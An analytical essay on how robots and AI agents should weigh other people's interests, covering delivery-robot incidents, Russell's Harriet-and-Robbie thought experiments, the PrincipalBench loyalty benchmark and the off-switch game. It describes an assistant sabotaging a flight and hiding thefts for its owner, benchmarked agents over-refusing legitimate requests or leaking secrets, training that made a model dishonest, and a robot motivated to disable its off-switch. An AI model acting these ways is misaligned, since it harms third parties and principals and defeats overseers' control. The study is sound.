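cost = time + *a* × distance + *b* × probability of a collision + *c* × discomfort + *w* × other people's delay

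Designers usually estimate people's discomfort from how close the robot passes. They define a zone around each person and penalise the robot more the further it enters.

In a hypothetical example, a robot reaches a kerb ramp while a wheelchair user is crossing the road towards the same ramp. The robot can drive down the ramp, which keeps her in the road until it has passed, or it can wait beside the ramp until she is on the pavement.

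| | Robot's time | Distance | Collision risk | Discomfort | Her delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 20 s | 12 m | 0.2% | 3 | 15 s |
| Wait | 35 s | 12 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 s |

Let *a* be 0.5, *b* 2,000 and *c* 1. The penalty for driving on is 20 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 33 points, plus 15*w* for her delay. The penalty for waiting is 35 + 6 + 2 = 43 points. The robot drives on if *w* is below about 0.67 and waits if it is above.

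Even with a *w* of 1, the objective counts fifteen seconds she spends in a traffic lane the same as fifteen seconds added to a pizza delivery. The collision term doesn't help, because it covers only collisions with the robot. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 100,000 points for a car hitting her, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that while she waits. Driving on then carries an extra expected penalty of 100 points, so the robot waits even if *w* is zero. In this case, whether the designers include the risk from cars matters more than how heavily they weigh delay.

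The robot in Pittsburgh was already on the ramp, and at least three faults could have kept it there. Its planner may have had no penalty for blocking people, so that backing off counted only as wasted time. Its sensors may have missed Ackerman, or missed a safe gap that everyone else on the crossing had used. Or Starship may have chosen kerb ramps as places for robots to wait, which would be a deployment fault. The test for a wrong objective is whether a robot with perfect sensors would have stayed where it was. The Pitt News describes waiting on ramps as the robots' general behaviour, which suggests a design choice more than a single misreading. Starship did change the software, but a software change could have corrected any of the three faults, so we can't infer from it which one was responsible.

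### A robot designed to give way

In September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot blocked Mark Chaney in West Hollywood, although the company had designed it to give way. Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding home on a mobility scooter when he came up behind the robot. Landymore's *Delivery Robot Torments Disabled Man* reports that it swerved into his path when he tried to pass and braked several times. It then cut across him and stopped, and he ran into the back of it. Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* adds Chaney's claim that the robot then backed into him.

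Serve said that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed someone close by and stopped completely, which the company calls its fail-safe state. If this account is right, the robot's objective did give weight to Chaney, but the system mispredicted his intentions. Giving more weight to his delay would not have corrected that error.

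For example, suppose that, compared with driving straight, moving aside saves the person behind 4 seconds if the robot correctly guesses which side they will take, and delays them by 10 seconds if it guesses wrong. Moving aside then saves them time on average only if the robot guesses right more than 71 per cent of the time. A robot that guesses right 70 per cent of the time should keep driving straight and let the person choose a side, however much weight it gives to other people.

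The robot's full stop is harder to blame on prediction and looks like a design flaw. Stopping is safe only if a stationary robot is harmless, which is roughly true for someone walking towards it, but not for someone accelerating a few feet behind. This account relies on Serve's own explanation, and a video can't confirm what the software predicted. Serve expressed regret, and Chaney asked it to set up an accessibility council.

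### Two crashes and a crowd in Chicago

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, hit a second shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* gives the dates and quotes an academic who says developers find pavements hard to predict because they are unstructured.

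No plausible objective rewards a delivery robot for driving into a shelter, so the obvious explanation is a perception failure, as with a scanner that cannot detect glass doors. Incomplete maps and human error are also possible causes. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* points out that American cities have much poorer maps of their pavements than of their roads, and that these maps may omit shelters. It also describes Coco's robots as remotely piloted, so a person may have made the mistake in the second crash.

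Both firms paid for the repairs. The city did not suspend its pilot programme, which runs until May 2027. Alderman Daniel La Spata told constituents that 83 per cent of those surveyed were firmly against the robots, and he moved to limit their spread in his ward. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports bans in two small areas of the city and a petition for a citywide suspension with about 4,400 signatures.

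On 31 August several Coco robots together blocked a Chicago pavement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error, which it said caused the robots to reroute at the same moment as they left their station for the day. That may fully explain the blockage, but a fault in the robots' objective could also have contributed. Most pavements have room for people to pass one robot, but perhaps not six. If each planner counts only the obstruction its own robot causes, all six can choose the same pavement because each incurs only a small penalty. Coco did not say in its statement how the robots chose their new route.

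### The people who step aside

Most encounters with delivery robots end without an incident because people get out of the way. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti watched the robots at work and saw people move aside or slow down to stay behind them (summarised in University of Nottingham, *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver*). A window cleaner paused his work to let a robot past and tapped it with his foot when it slowed. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, recorded people changing path in similar ways in West Hollywood, but from only 25 observations.

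This is a problem for anyone setting *w* from the robots' own records. If a pedestrian steps into the gutter early enough to avoid a collision or delay to the robot, the log shows a clear pavement, and nothing in it would lead the planner to choose a different route. Few people complain about having to step aside. The official who runs Santa Monica's programme, where Coco has 50 to 100 robots, says in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints are infrequent. That is some evidence that serious trouble is rare there, but not that the robots never inconvenience pedestrians.

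*Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) examined who bears this burden in a hospital, more than a decade before the Pittsburgh incident. The ethnographic study used close observation and interviews at a hospital with TUG, an autonomous delivery robot made by Aethon. TUG was a box on wheels that carried drugs and linen and announced its arrivals aloud. Post-partum wards, which look after mothers after a birth, fitted it into their routine. On medical wards, including oncology, it had a negative effect on work, and staff resisted it.

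The robot and its settings were the same on both wards, so the difference came from the wards themselves, and Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute it to the patients. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions, thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits to them, and worked in corridors where traffic and clutter stopped it. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that TUG ran at fixed hours and needed somebody to load it. In the post-natal unit a maintenance worker was always there to do so, while oncology staff often had to leave what they were doing to take a patient to surgery.

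The hospital got its deliveries, but the oncology staff had to put up with a robot that did not give way. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes one who stood aside for patients, "but it just barrels right on". A nurse complained that it kept announcing itself while she was on the phone. Perception was partly at fault, since TUG could not distinguish a good moment from a bad one. But better sensors would have changed little unless the design also penalised interruptions. The timetable was a deployment decision. Aethon used the findings to improve the robot, according to UW–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010).

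Later hospital robots have had a mixed reception too. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies, found 14 that reported a positive effect on staff. An intensive-care nurse at a hospital near Seattle told Proof News, for *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, that a 300-pound robot called Moxi often got lost and could not manage lift buttons. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that a hospital group has dropped 14 robots, and lists lift access and the support of nurses among the conditions for success. These are failures of execution and deployment, and a kinder objective would not solve the problems with lifts.

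*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns against applying results from one hospital to another, because layouts, tasks and handovers differ. It also proposes judging robots by the working time they free up for staff as well as by trips. Like the number of doses taken, the number of trips is a poor metric. A robot that makes forty trips a day gets the same score even if it interrupts a nurse on every trip.

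### An angle between selfish and selfless

A planner with a term for other people's delay already has an other-regarding objective. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, gives designers a standard way to set the weight, and lets them estimate the weight that people use themselves. Psychologists developed it to describe how a person divides things between themselves and someone else. It expresses the person's attitude as an angle θ:

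utility = cos(θ) × own reward + sin(θ) × other's reward

At 0° only the person's own reward counts, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. Below 0°, the person gains from the other's loss, which psychologists call a competitive orientation. *RACE-SM* (2024), which applies these angles to cars joining a motorway, attributes the ring diagram of them to Griesinger.

In the ramp example, let the wheelchair user's reward be minus the seconds she loses, and the robot's own reward be minus all its other costs. That gives the following utilities:

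| θ | Drive on | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −33.0 | −43.0 | Drive on |
| 30° | −36.1 | −37.2 | Drive on |
| 45° | −33.9 | −30.4 | Wait |
| 90° | −15.0 | 0.0 | Wait |

Dividing the formula by cos(θ) shows that the angle expresses the same weight as before, with *w* = tan(θ). The robot changes its choice at about 34°, where tan(θ) is 0.67.

Schwarting and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to driverless cars in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. Their car estimates an angle for each of the other drivers from how they move. It then models the traffic as a game in which every driver maximises the utility above, given what the others do. It solves the game to predict what will happen and to choose its own move. They tested it on merging and on left turns across oncoming traffic, in simulation and against recordings of human drivers. Including the angle reduced errors in predicting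 the human drivers' paths by 25 per cent.

That is good evidence that drivers differ in how much they give way and that a machine can detect the difference from their movements, but it isn't evidence that a robot with a larger angle does less harm. A car that can accurately estimate who will yield could use the estimate to push in ahead of the most generous driver.

*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the angle to shape how autonomous cars behave. It argues that because human drivers vary so much, the autonomous cars should act for the group rather than rely on those drivers' goodwill. The cars learn to make room for a merging vehicle, partly by influencing the human drivers around them. Their objective includes the distance that all the vehicles travel as well as avoiding collisions, so it also takes into account how braking slows the drivers behind.

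When there are more than two parties, designers have to decide how to combine the other parties' rewards. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) weighs a driver's own reward against the average reward of the vehicles nearby. An average is convenient in traffic, where the nearby vehicles are much alike, but it would work badly at a kerb ramp. Suppose four people on foot can step round the robot without delay and the wheelchair user loses 15 seconds. The average loss is 3 seconds, so the robot waits only if *w* exceeds 3.3, an angle of about 73°. The more people who can step round the robot, the less her delay counts. Using the total loss or the largest single loss avoids this.

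A robot can also learn to behave politely by copying people, but it may copy their biases too. If it imitates how people move, it may come closer to members of some groups than others, or make some groups wait longer. Brandão, Magnusson and Mansouri (2022), in *Responsible Robotics*, describe work by Hurtado, Londoño and Valada on this danger.

The results of tests of whether people accept a robot's behaviour also depend on whom the researchers ask. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital watched ten videos of a simulated robot whose planner takes people into account. They rated its behaviour about 82 per cent acceptable on average, and the researchers conclude that people would tolerate even a robot that blocked their way in a narrow corridor. But people watching a video are not in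 a hurry to get past the robot, and those who objected to TUG were mostly nurses and other ward staff.

### Who goes first

Robots cannot settle a standoff by choosing a different angle. A consultant quoted by Next City saw two delivery robots in Miami block each other head-on until one backed out. Suppose each robot can advance or back out. The table gives invented numbers for the seconds lost by the first robot and then by the second.

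| | Second advances | Second backs out |
|---|---|---|
| First advances | 30, 30 | 0, 10 |
| First backs out | 10, 0 | 20, 20 |

Whether a robot is selfish or completely selfless, it does best by doing the opposite of what the other robot does. If the other robot advances, backing out reduces the loss for both, and if the other backs out, advancing reduces it. This is true at every angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (completely selfless). Two considerate robots can therefore block each other as easily as two selfish ones, for example when each backs out to let the other pass.

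A right-of-way rule solves this. Pennsylvania adopted one in 2020, the year after the incident in Pittsburgh. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, the state's Act 106 classes delivery robots as pedestrians, so drivers must yield to them at crossings, but the robots must yield to people on foot and cyclists. This duty is a constraint rather than one goal to be weighed against others. It still depends on perception, because a robot can't yield to someone it hasn't detected. Serve's robot also got in the way while trying to yield.

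The rule does not let pedestrians delay a robot indefinitely. Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor in the headline, protests by standing in front of robots, and estimates that she usually delays them by 10 to 15 minutes. Philadelphia police cited her for disorderly conduct when she refused to move.

Some cities regulate where the robots may go instead of how they behave. According to MyJoyOnline, Toronto has kept them off its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas. Glendale, in California, is considering a temporary ban while it works out rules on accessibility, insurance and crowded streets. A ban protects wheelchair users whichever part of the robot is at fault, but the city also loses the deliveries.

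Next City reports that robot operators have been more willing than driverless-car firms to share data with cities, including the location of obstructions. A city could use records of where robots stop, and for how long, to identify which ramps they block. To find out why a robot stayed on a ramp, investigators would also need its record of what it detected and how it scored the alternatives.

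## A personal assistant loyal only to its owner

A personal assistant with access to its owner's calendar, email and bank account could harm people it never meets. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) explores this danger with a thought experiment about a woman called Harriet and her robot, Robbie. Robbie has a single-principal objective, meaning that it considers only Harriet's preferences, and Russell calls such a machine loyal.

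Harriet discovers that she has agreed to dinner with her husband at seven, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a meeting with the secretary-general at 7:30 the same evening. Robbie had warned her, but she had overruled it. Robbie now solves the problem by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. The secretary-general apologises and offers to meet for lunch the next day.

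Robbie understands what Harriet wants and plans well, so better senses or planning would not have helped the people on the plane. What happens to them depends on whether Harriet cares about other people. If she does, a delayed plane would displease her, and a loyal Robbie would never delay it. If she is indifferent, Robbie may also take money from strangers' bank accounts. Russell also considers a sadistic Harriet, whose robot would look for ways to hurt people and then tell her about their suffering so that she could enjoy it.

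If Harriet were indifferent to other people, some of her robot's bad behaviour would still be legal. It would push in at the supermarket checkout, and on the way home it would walk past someone having a heart attack because stopping would let her ice cream melt. Russell thinks this behaviour would be intolerable on a large scale, and that lawmakers would have to pass hundreds of new laws every day to close the loopholes machines found. He suggests that people mostly leave loopholes alone because they understand the moral principle behind a law or aren't ingenious enough to find the gap.

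### Making the owner pay

Strict liability would make Harriet, or Robbie's manufacturer, pay for any harm Robbie does, just as most American states make a dog's owner pay if it bites a child in a park. A loyal robot would then have a reason to avoid harming people, to spare Harriet the expense. Russell objects that it would have an equally good reason to avoid detection.

In an invented example, Robbie can take $100 from a stranger's account, and Harriet will have to pay $1,000 if anyone traces the theft. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the theft loses her $100 on average, so Robbie leaves the account alone. But if Robbie can cut the chance to 2 per cent by routing the money through other accounts, at a cost of $10, the theft gains her an average of $100 − $20 − $10 = $70. A fine of $10,000 would make the theft unprofitable again, but it would also make further concealment more valuable.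 Liability works better for dog bites because a dog can't conceal that it has bitten someone.

It also depends on the victim being able to complain. Shi and DiFranzo's *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined what 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, revealed about how people can check and correct an agent's actions. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 documents, but a way to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. The paper gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company may have a complete technical record of the cancellation, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nobody to contact. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a random sample, and companies may have complaint procedures they do not publish. The audit is therefore evidence about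 what outsiders, such as the passenger, can see.

### The robot that leaves for Somalia

Russell concludes that a loyal robot must consider other people's preferences as well as its owner's. The simplest way is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, as utilitarians do. He thinks designers can demand more of machines than society demands of people, because machines have no rights that may conflict with a duty to serve others. He expects society to require robots to sacrifice themselves to save human lives.

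But an impartial robot also causes problems. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry after missing lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, tells her to make her own dinner and leaves. Russell says she might be proud of Robbie but would also wonder why she had spent so much money on it. He argues that no one would buy such a robot, so no one would build one and humanity would not benefit. This argument applies better to households than to charities, which could buy impartial robots to help people in places like Somalia.

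He suggests several possible solutions. Robbie could keep some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for it. Society could compensate her for the time Robbie spends on other people. Robots could also coordinate so that they didn't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not need to go.

### Would people buy a machine that might sacrifice them?

Surveys about driverless cars partly test Russell's claim. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of people in the United States. In most of the scenarios, a car could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

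In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, some with a family member beside them, and still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

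In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different car programs. The program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 when participants considered buying a car with it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone does better if all cars minimise deaths but is tempted to let other people buy those cars.

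A law could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, however, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. If, to use invented numbers, driverless cars would prevent 9,000 road deaths a year and the law would prevent another 50, a one-year delay would cancel out 180 years of the law's benefit.

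These results support a weaker claim than Russell's. People say they are much less likely to buy a machine that might sacrifice them for strangers, but a median of 19 is compatible with some people buying one, and even the protective car scored only 50. The car is also only loosely comparable to Robbie. It would kill its owner in an extremely rare emergency and drive her to work on all other days, whereas Robbie leaves its owner on what may be its first evening. An impartial household robot could well sell worse than an impartial car, even though its owner would lose much less than her life.

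The participants earned 25 cents each and weren't spending their own money. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that such participants may not represent the American public, and that opinion may change as people get used to the technology. A commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the scenarios gave people only partial information and that the questions don't fully account for willingness to buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

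Other research suggests that the conflict between self-interest and morality has limits and varies between countries. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a study by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's point of view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Yet most of them still favoured sacrificing the passenger. However, the study measured what people thought was right, and Bonnefon and colleagues found a gap between such judgements and purchases. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, which covers attitudes in Britain and Japan, notes that in an international survey people in Western countries preferred saving the most lives much more strongly than people in Eastern countries did. An American survey may therefore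 be a poor guide to what people in Japan would approve of or buy.

### Why one weight is not enough

If Harriet will not buy an impartial robot, a manufacturer could offer her one that favours her but gives other people some weight. The economist Robin Hanson rejects this compromise in his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, because any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her.

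An example with invented numbers shows how far he is right. Suppose Robbie subtracts *w* times other people's loss from Harriet's gain, counting help they don't get as a loss, and acts whenever the result is positive. The last column of the table below gives the value of *w* above which Robbie stops doing what the first column describes.

| What Robbie does | Harriet's gain | Other people's loss | Stops if *w* is above |
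|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps a queue of ten people | 5 minutes | 10 minutes (1 each) | 0.5 |
| Takes money from a stranger | $100 | $100 | 1 |
| Delays a plane carrying 150 people by an hour | An evening worth 15 hours to her | 150 hours | 0.1 |
| Walks past a heart attack to save the ice cream | 1 point | 10,000 points | 0.0001 |
| Stays at home for a month instead of saving a life in Somalia | 500 points | 10,000 points | 0.05 |

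Harriet keeps Robbie only if *w* is below 0.05. At that weight, Robbie would help the person with the heart attack, since ice cream matters little by comparison, but it would also jump the queue, delay the plane and take the $100. If the designers raise *w* to 0.6, Robbie waits its turn and does not delay the plane, but it still takes the $100 and also leaves for Somalia.

Hanson is therefore right about theft but overstates the case about queues. Jumping a queue wastes more time than it saves, so a moderate weight on other people prevents it. If a theft only moves money from one person to another, the thief gains as much as the victim loses, so no weight below 1 prevents it. In practice the victim usually loses more. If the stranger also spends $30 worth of time dealing with the bank, Robbie stops stealing once *w* is above about 0.77.

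Giving the stranger's utility the same weight as Harriet's doesn't always protect him. Economists generally assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose the value of money to a person is its natural logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. If Harriet has $1,000 and the stranger has $10,000, taking $100 from him and giving it to her raises her utility by 0.095 and lowers his by 0.010. An impartial Robbie would take the money, and so would any Robbie with a *w* below about 9.5.

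### When other people have robots too

Hanson also defends loyal machines. He thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, he argues, the other robots will watch for thefts and broken norms and coordinate to discourage them. He sees no reason to expect more cheating from clever robot servants than from clever human ones.

In the earlier example, Robbie could then no longer reduce the chance of detection to 2 per cent. If the bank's software keeps it at 20 per cent, the theft loses Harriet money and Robbie doesn't attempt it. The reply is plausible for banks, which stand to lose a lot and can pay for good protection. Whether it holds in general depends on whether hiding a theft turns out to be easier than detecting one, and neither Russell nor Hanson shows which is more likely.

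Small losses are harder to police. Each person in the queue loses one minute to Robbie. If objecting takes two minutes, no robot that serves only its own owner will object, although the ten people lose ten minutes in total. The robots could agree that one of them will object and that the owners will split the two minutes, which comes to 12 seconds each. Hanson assumes that they would manage something like this, but machines that can coordinate to enforce norms could also coordinate against the public, as sellers' agents might do to keep prices high. Policing also wouldn't help the person having a heart attack, because Robbie breaks no rule by walking past. People too poor to own a robot would have to rely on whatever help other people's robots gave them.

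### Counting harms more heavily than benefits

Readers disputed one way out in the comments under Hanson's review. One comment says that a negative weight on harming people is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. A reply says it isn't, because a utility function can treat losses and gains differently if it has some notion of the status quo. The reply is correct. Robbie could maximise

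Harriet's gain + *b* × other people's gains − *h* × other people's losses

where *b* is the weight on benefits and *h* is the weight on harms, both measured from how things stand before Robbie acts. Let *b* be 0.01 and *h* be 2. Saving the person with the heart attack is now worth 100 points and costs one, so Robbie stops to help. Going to Somalia is also worth 100 points but costs Harriet 500, so it stays at home. The theft scores 100 − 200, the queue 5 − 20 and the plane 15 − 300, so Robbie does none of them. No single weight could produce all five of these results.

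However, many ordinary actions impose small losses on other people. Suppose Harriet wants the last table at a restaurant, which is worth 10 points to her, and another couple who would have booked it five minutes later will lose 8. With *h* at 2, Robbie scores the booking at 10 − 16 and refuses to make it. For the same reason it might refuse to bid for a house or haggle over a car. The designers have to decide which losses count as harms, much as Yang and colleagues had to choose a baseline before they could say that an assistant had disempowered anyone. They could count the stranger's loss and not the couple's, because the stranger owned his $100 and the couple never had the table. But ownership can't be the only test, because the people in the queue are entitled to their turn by custom, without owning anything. Designers who put a weight on harms therefore have to rely on law and manners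 to determine what each person is entitled to.

It can also be outweighed. If $100 of the stranger's money would let Harriet accept an offer worth $1,000 to her, the theft scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, so Robbie steals after all.

### Laws and interfaces as constraints

No gain to its owner can outweigh a constraint against stealing, and Robbie has no reason to hide thefts because it will never commit one. The law is an obvious source of constraints because it already exists and applies to everyone. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers, including O'Keefe and colleagues' *Law-Following AI*, a legal analysis of designing agents to obey human laws. It also reports that Singapore appears to be the only country with a formal framework written specifically for AI agents, which it released in January 2026. A law-abiding agent would therefore mostly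 be following laws that legislators wrote for people.

Those laws would rule out the theft but not the legal items on Russell's list, including the queue and the heart attack. They could also be too strict. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) imagine someone on the way to hospital who asks a self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit. They suggest that the assistant might remind her that speeding is illegal and let her accept responsibility. This is sensible for speeding, but it turns the law from a constraint into a warning. If an owner could accept responsibility for theft in the same way, her assistant could steal for her, like the robot of Russell's indifferent Harriet, so someone has to decide which laws an owner may override.

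Russell thinks it makes little sense to build machines that follow moral rules even when the consequences are highly undesirable. But he accepts that a machine with limited computing power may do more good by following rules than by calculating everything afresh, just as a chess program does better with a catalogue of standard openings. He would also count the distress people feel when someone breaks a rule they believe in, but he would not give it infinite weight, so a big enough gain could still outweigh any of his rules.

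Agency law covers people who act for others, such as estate agents and company representatives. It uses "principal" in much the same sense as here, and it usually deals with three parties: the principal, the agent and the third parties the agent deals with. An agent's acts can bind the principal, which gives third parties some protection. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) cite the case of a passenger who was promised a price by Air Canada's chatbot that the airline did not want to offer. The airline was liable for what its chatbot told him.

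Desai and Riedl do not think the law can treat software just like a human agent, because the law disciplines human agents through incentives and penalties. A human assistant who steals for her employer may go to prison. Robbie has nothing of its own to lose, so a penalty would influence it only by affecting Harriet. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to specify which harms to avoid, then look for ways to engineer software that avoids them.

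One of their tools is the application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. An airline's API might let Robbie change Harriet's seat but include no command for delaying a plane. The airline's computers enforce this limit whatever Robbie's objective is, so Harriet cannot weaken it by choosing a more ruthless assistant. The limit holds only if the airline's security is good enough, and Russell's Robbie evidently found a way round it.

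### The case for loyalty

Desai and Riedl also point out that computer science's account of agents omits two central concerns of agency law, loyalty and conflicts of interest. This matters because most people who use an assistant didn't build it. Suppose Harriet asks her assistant to recommend a kettle. One kettle would leave her $20 better off and pay the assistant's maker a commission of $1. Another would leave her $12 better off and pay the maker $6. If the assistant maximises its maker's income, its principal is the maker rather than Harriet, and it recommends the second kettle.

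Aguirre and colleagues wrote their defence of loyalty with conflicts of interest in mind. Companies give away digital services and make money from them in ways users rarely notice, such as collecting their data or steering their purchases. A loyal system, by their definition, minimises these conflicts, reveals those that remain and puts the user's interests first. Doctors and lawyers already owe their clients a duty of this kind. Aguirre and colleagues think a machine could be more loyal than a lawyer, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

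They argue that disclosure alone would not achieve this. Companies that may keep any conflict of interest they declare will bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads. Where regulators forbid that, the notices become so common that people dismiss them without looking, as they do with privacy notices in Europe. Loyalty also makes an assistant more useful, because people who trust it will tell it more, and it can use what they say to serve them better.

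Aguirre and colleagues reply to Russell's story about the plane. In their view, true loyalty means reflecting the user's values and social etiquette as well as her immediate wishes, so a loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would. Designers could build this consideration into simple assistants. In more advanced ones, the user could set how much weight other people receive, above a required minimum. A very sophisticated assistant could learn that weight from her decisions, within hard ethical limits. They concede that none of this would stop a bad person from using an assistant for bad ends, but they expect new laws and norms to develop in response.

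The required minimum would protect other people less than it seems to. A minimum of 0.5 deals with queues, but preventing simple theft would require a minimum of at least 1, which would make the user's robot impartial. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the hard limits.

Learning the weight from the user's decisions is also risky if the assistant assumes there is only one weight to learn. Russell's own model of altruism makes this assumption. It defines a person's overall utility as her own wellbeing plus someone else's wellbeing multiplied by a "caring factor", which is positive for a kind person, zero for a selfish one and negative for a sadist. A robot that served Harriet's overall utility would use her caring factor as its *w*. Suppose she gives 1 per cent of her income to famine relief and has never stolen anything. The robot would infer a low caring factor from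 her donations, and would then infer that she would be glad to have the stranger's $100. To model Harriet correctly, it would have to learn separately how much she does for others and what she refuses to do to them.

### Agents that speak for their owners

Language models already negotiate, make calls and screen messages on people's behalf. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether the models stay loyal to the people they act for. Developers train most assistants to help the person they are talking to, but an agent that sells a car for its owner spends much of its time talking to the buyer.

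In one of their examples, the seller asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent not to reveal this minimum. The buyer asks for the seller's lowest price, and the agent reveals it. When the buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, the agent accepts, subject to checking with the seller, even though the offer is below her minimum. It also weakens her position by telling the buyer she is "pretty motivated". The opposite failure is for an agent to be so suspicious that it won't help its own principal, for example by refusing to summarise the seller's own notes.

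Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, contains 75 tasks. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of these, each with three different sets of instructions. Another language model played the other party, and two more judged the results. A model failed a task if it harmed its principal's interests, whether by saying too much, giving in or refusing a legitimate request. Nine of the models failed between 5.5 and 19.5 per cent of the time. Three failed between 53.6 and 75.3 per cent of the time, and one, GLM-4.6, came in between at 46 per cent. The two main groups failed in different ways:

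| Share of conversations with this failure | Nine more successful models | Three least successful models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% | 67% |
| Revealed a secret | 12% | 3% |

The three least successful models, which included GPT-5, kept secrets mainly by refusing to do much. A benchmark that counted only leaks would have ranked them first. Models from the same company did not always perform alike, since one of Alibaba's Qwen models was in the better group and another had the worst score.

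Li and Shi then wrote seven rules for agents. One is to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. Another is to decline without naming what is being withheld, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history to share. In a single run, the rules cut the better Qwen model's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44 to 76 per cent. The rules sometimes made an agent mistake its own principal for the stranger. In a separate test, this happened in 9 of 12 conversations, and a label identifying the speaker reduced that to 3.

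Claude Sonnet's failure rate of 19.4 per cent is no evidence that the rules helped, although the paper presents it as an achievement of the rules. The figure is an average that includes runs without the rules, and in those runs the model failed 19 per cent of the time. Li and Shi also claim that agents face a structural limit, because every method they tried reduced leaks but increased refusals, or the reverse. This claim goes further than their results, since they ran the rules on all 13 models but tried retraining on only two small ones. One of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average rate of only 5.5 per cent for all failures combined, although its rate varied widely between runs.

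Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles bills and customer-service disputes by phone, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. The two researchers say an AI coding agent carried out the planning, experiments and writing under their direction. They expect human opponents to be harder to resist than the scripted ones in their tests.

PrincipalBench measures loyalty much more closely than fairness. One category of task protects outsiders by testing whether an agent reveals, for instance, who else witnessed an incident. But the specific failures the judges flag are leaks, leaked limits and refusals. None of these covers lying to the buyer about the car's brakes, though such a lie could help the seller a great deal.

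Anthropic has met this side of the problem in training its own models. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote, the company had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest as a result, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi treat this as another case of their trade-off between leaks and refusals. It looks closer to Russell's problem, since the training that made the model a tougher representative also made it less honest, and leaving it out gave the model's principal worse deals.

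## A household robot that is unsure what its owners want

A household robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's summary of his thought experiment, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on is a means to the robot's goal, as it would be for almost any goal, so the robot has this reason even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or any interest of its own.

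In an invented example, a robot scores 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. It expects 0.95 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch first. The owner may have a good reason to press the switch, such as a baby crawling across the robot's path, but a robot that counts only coffee treats being switched off as nothing more than a failure to deliver it.

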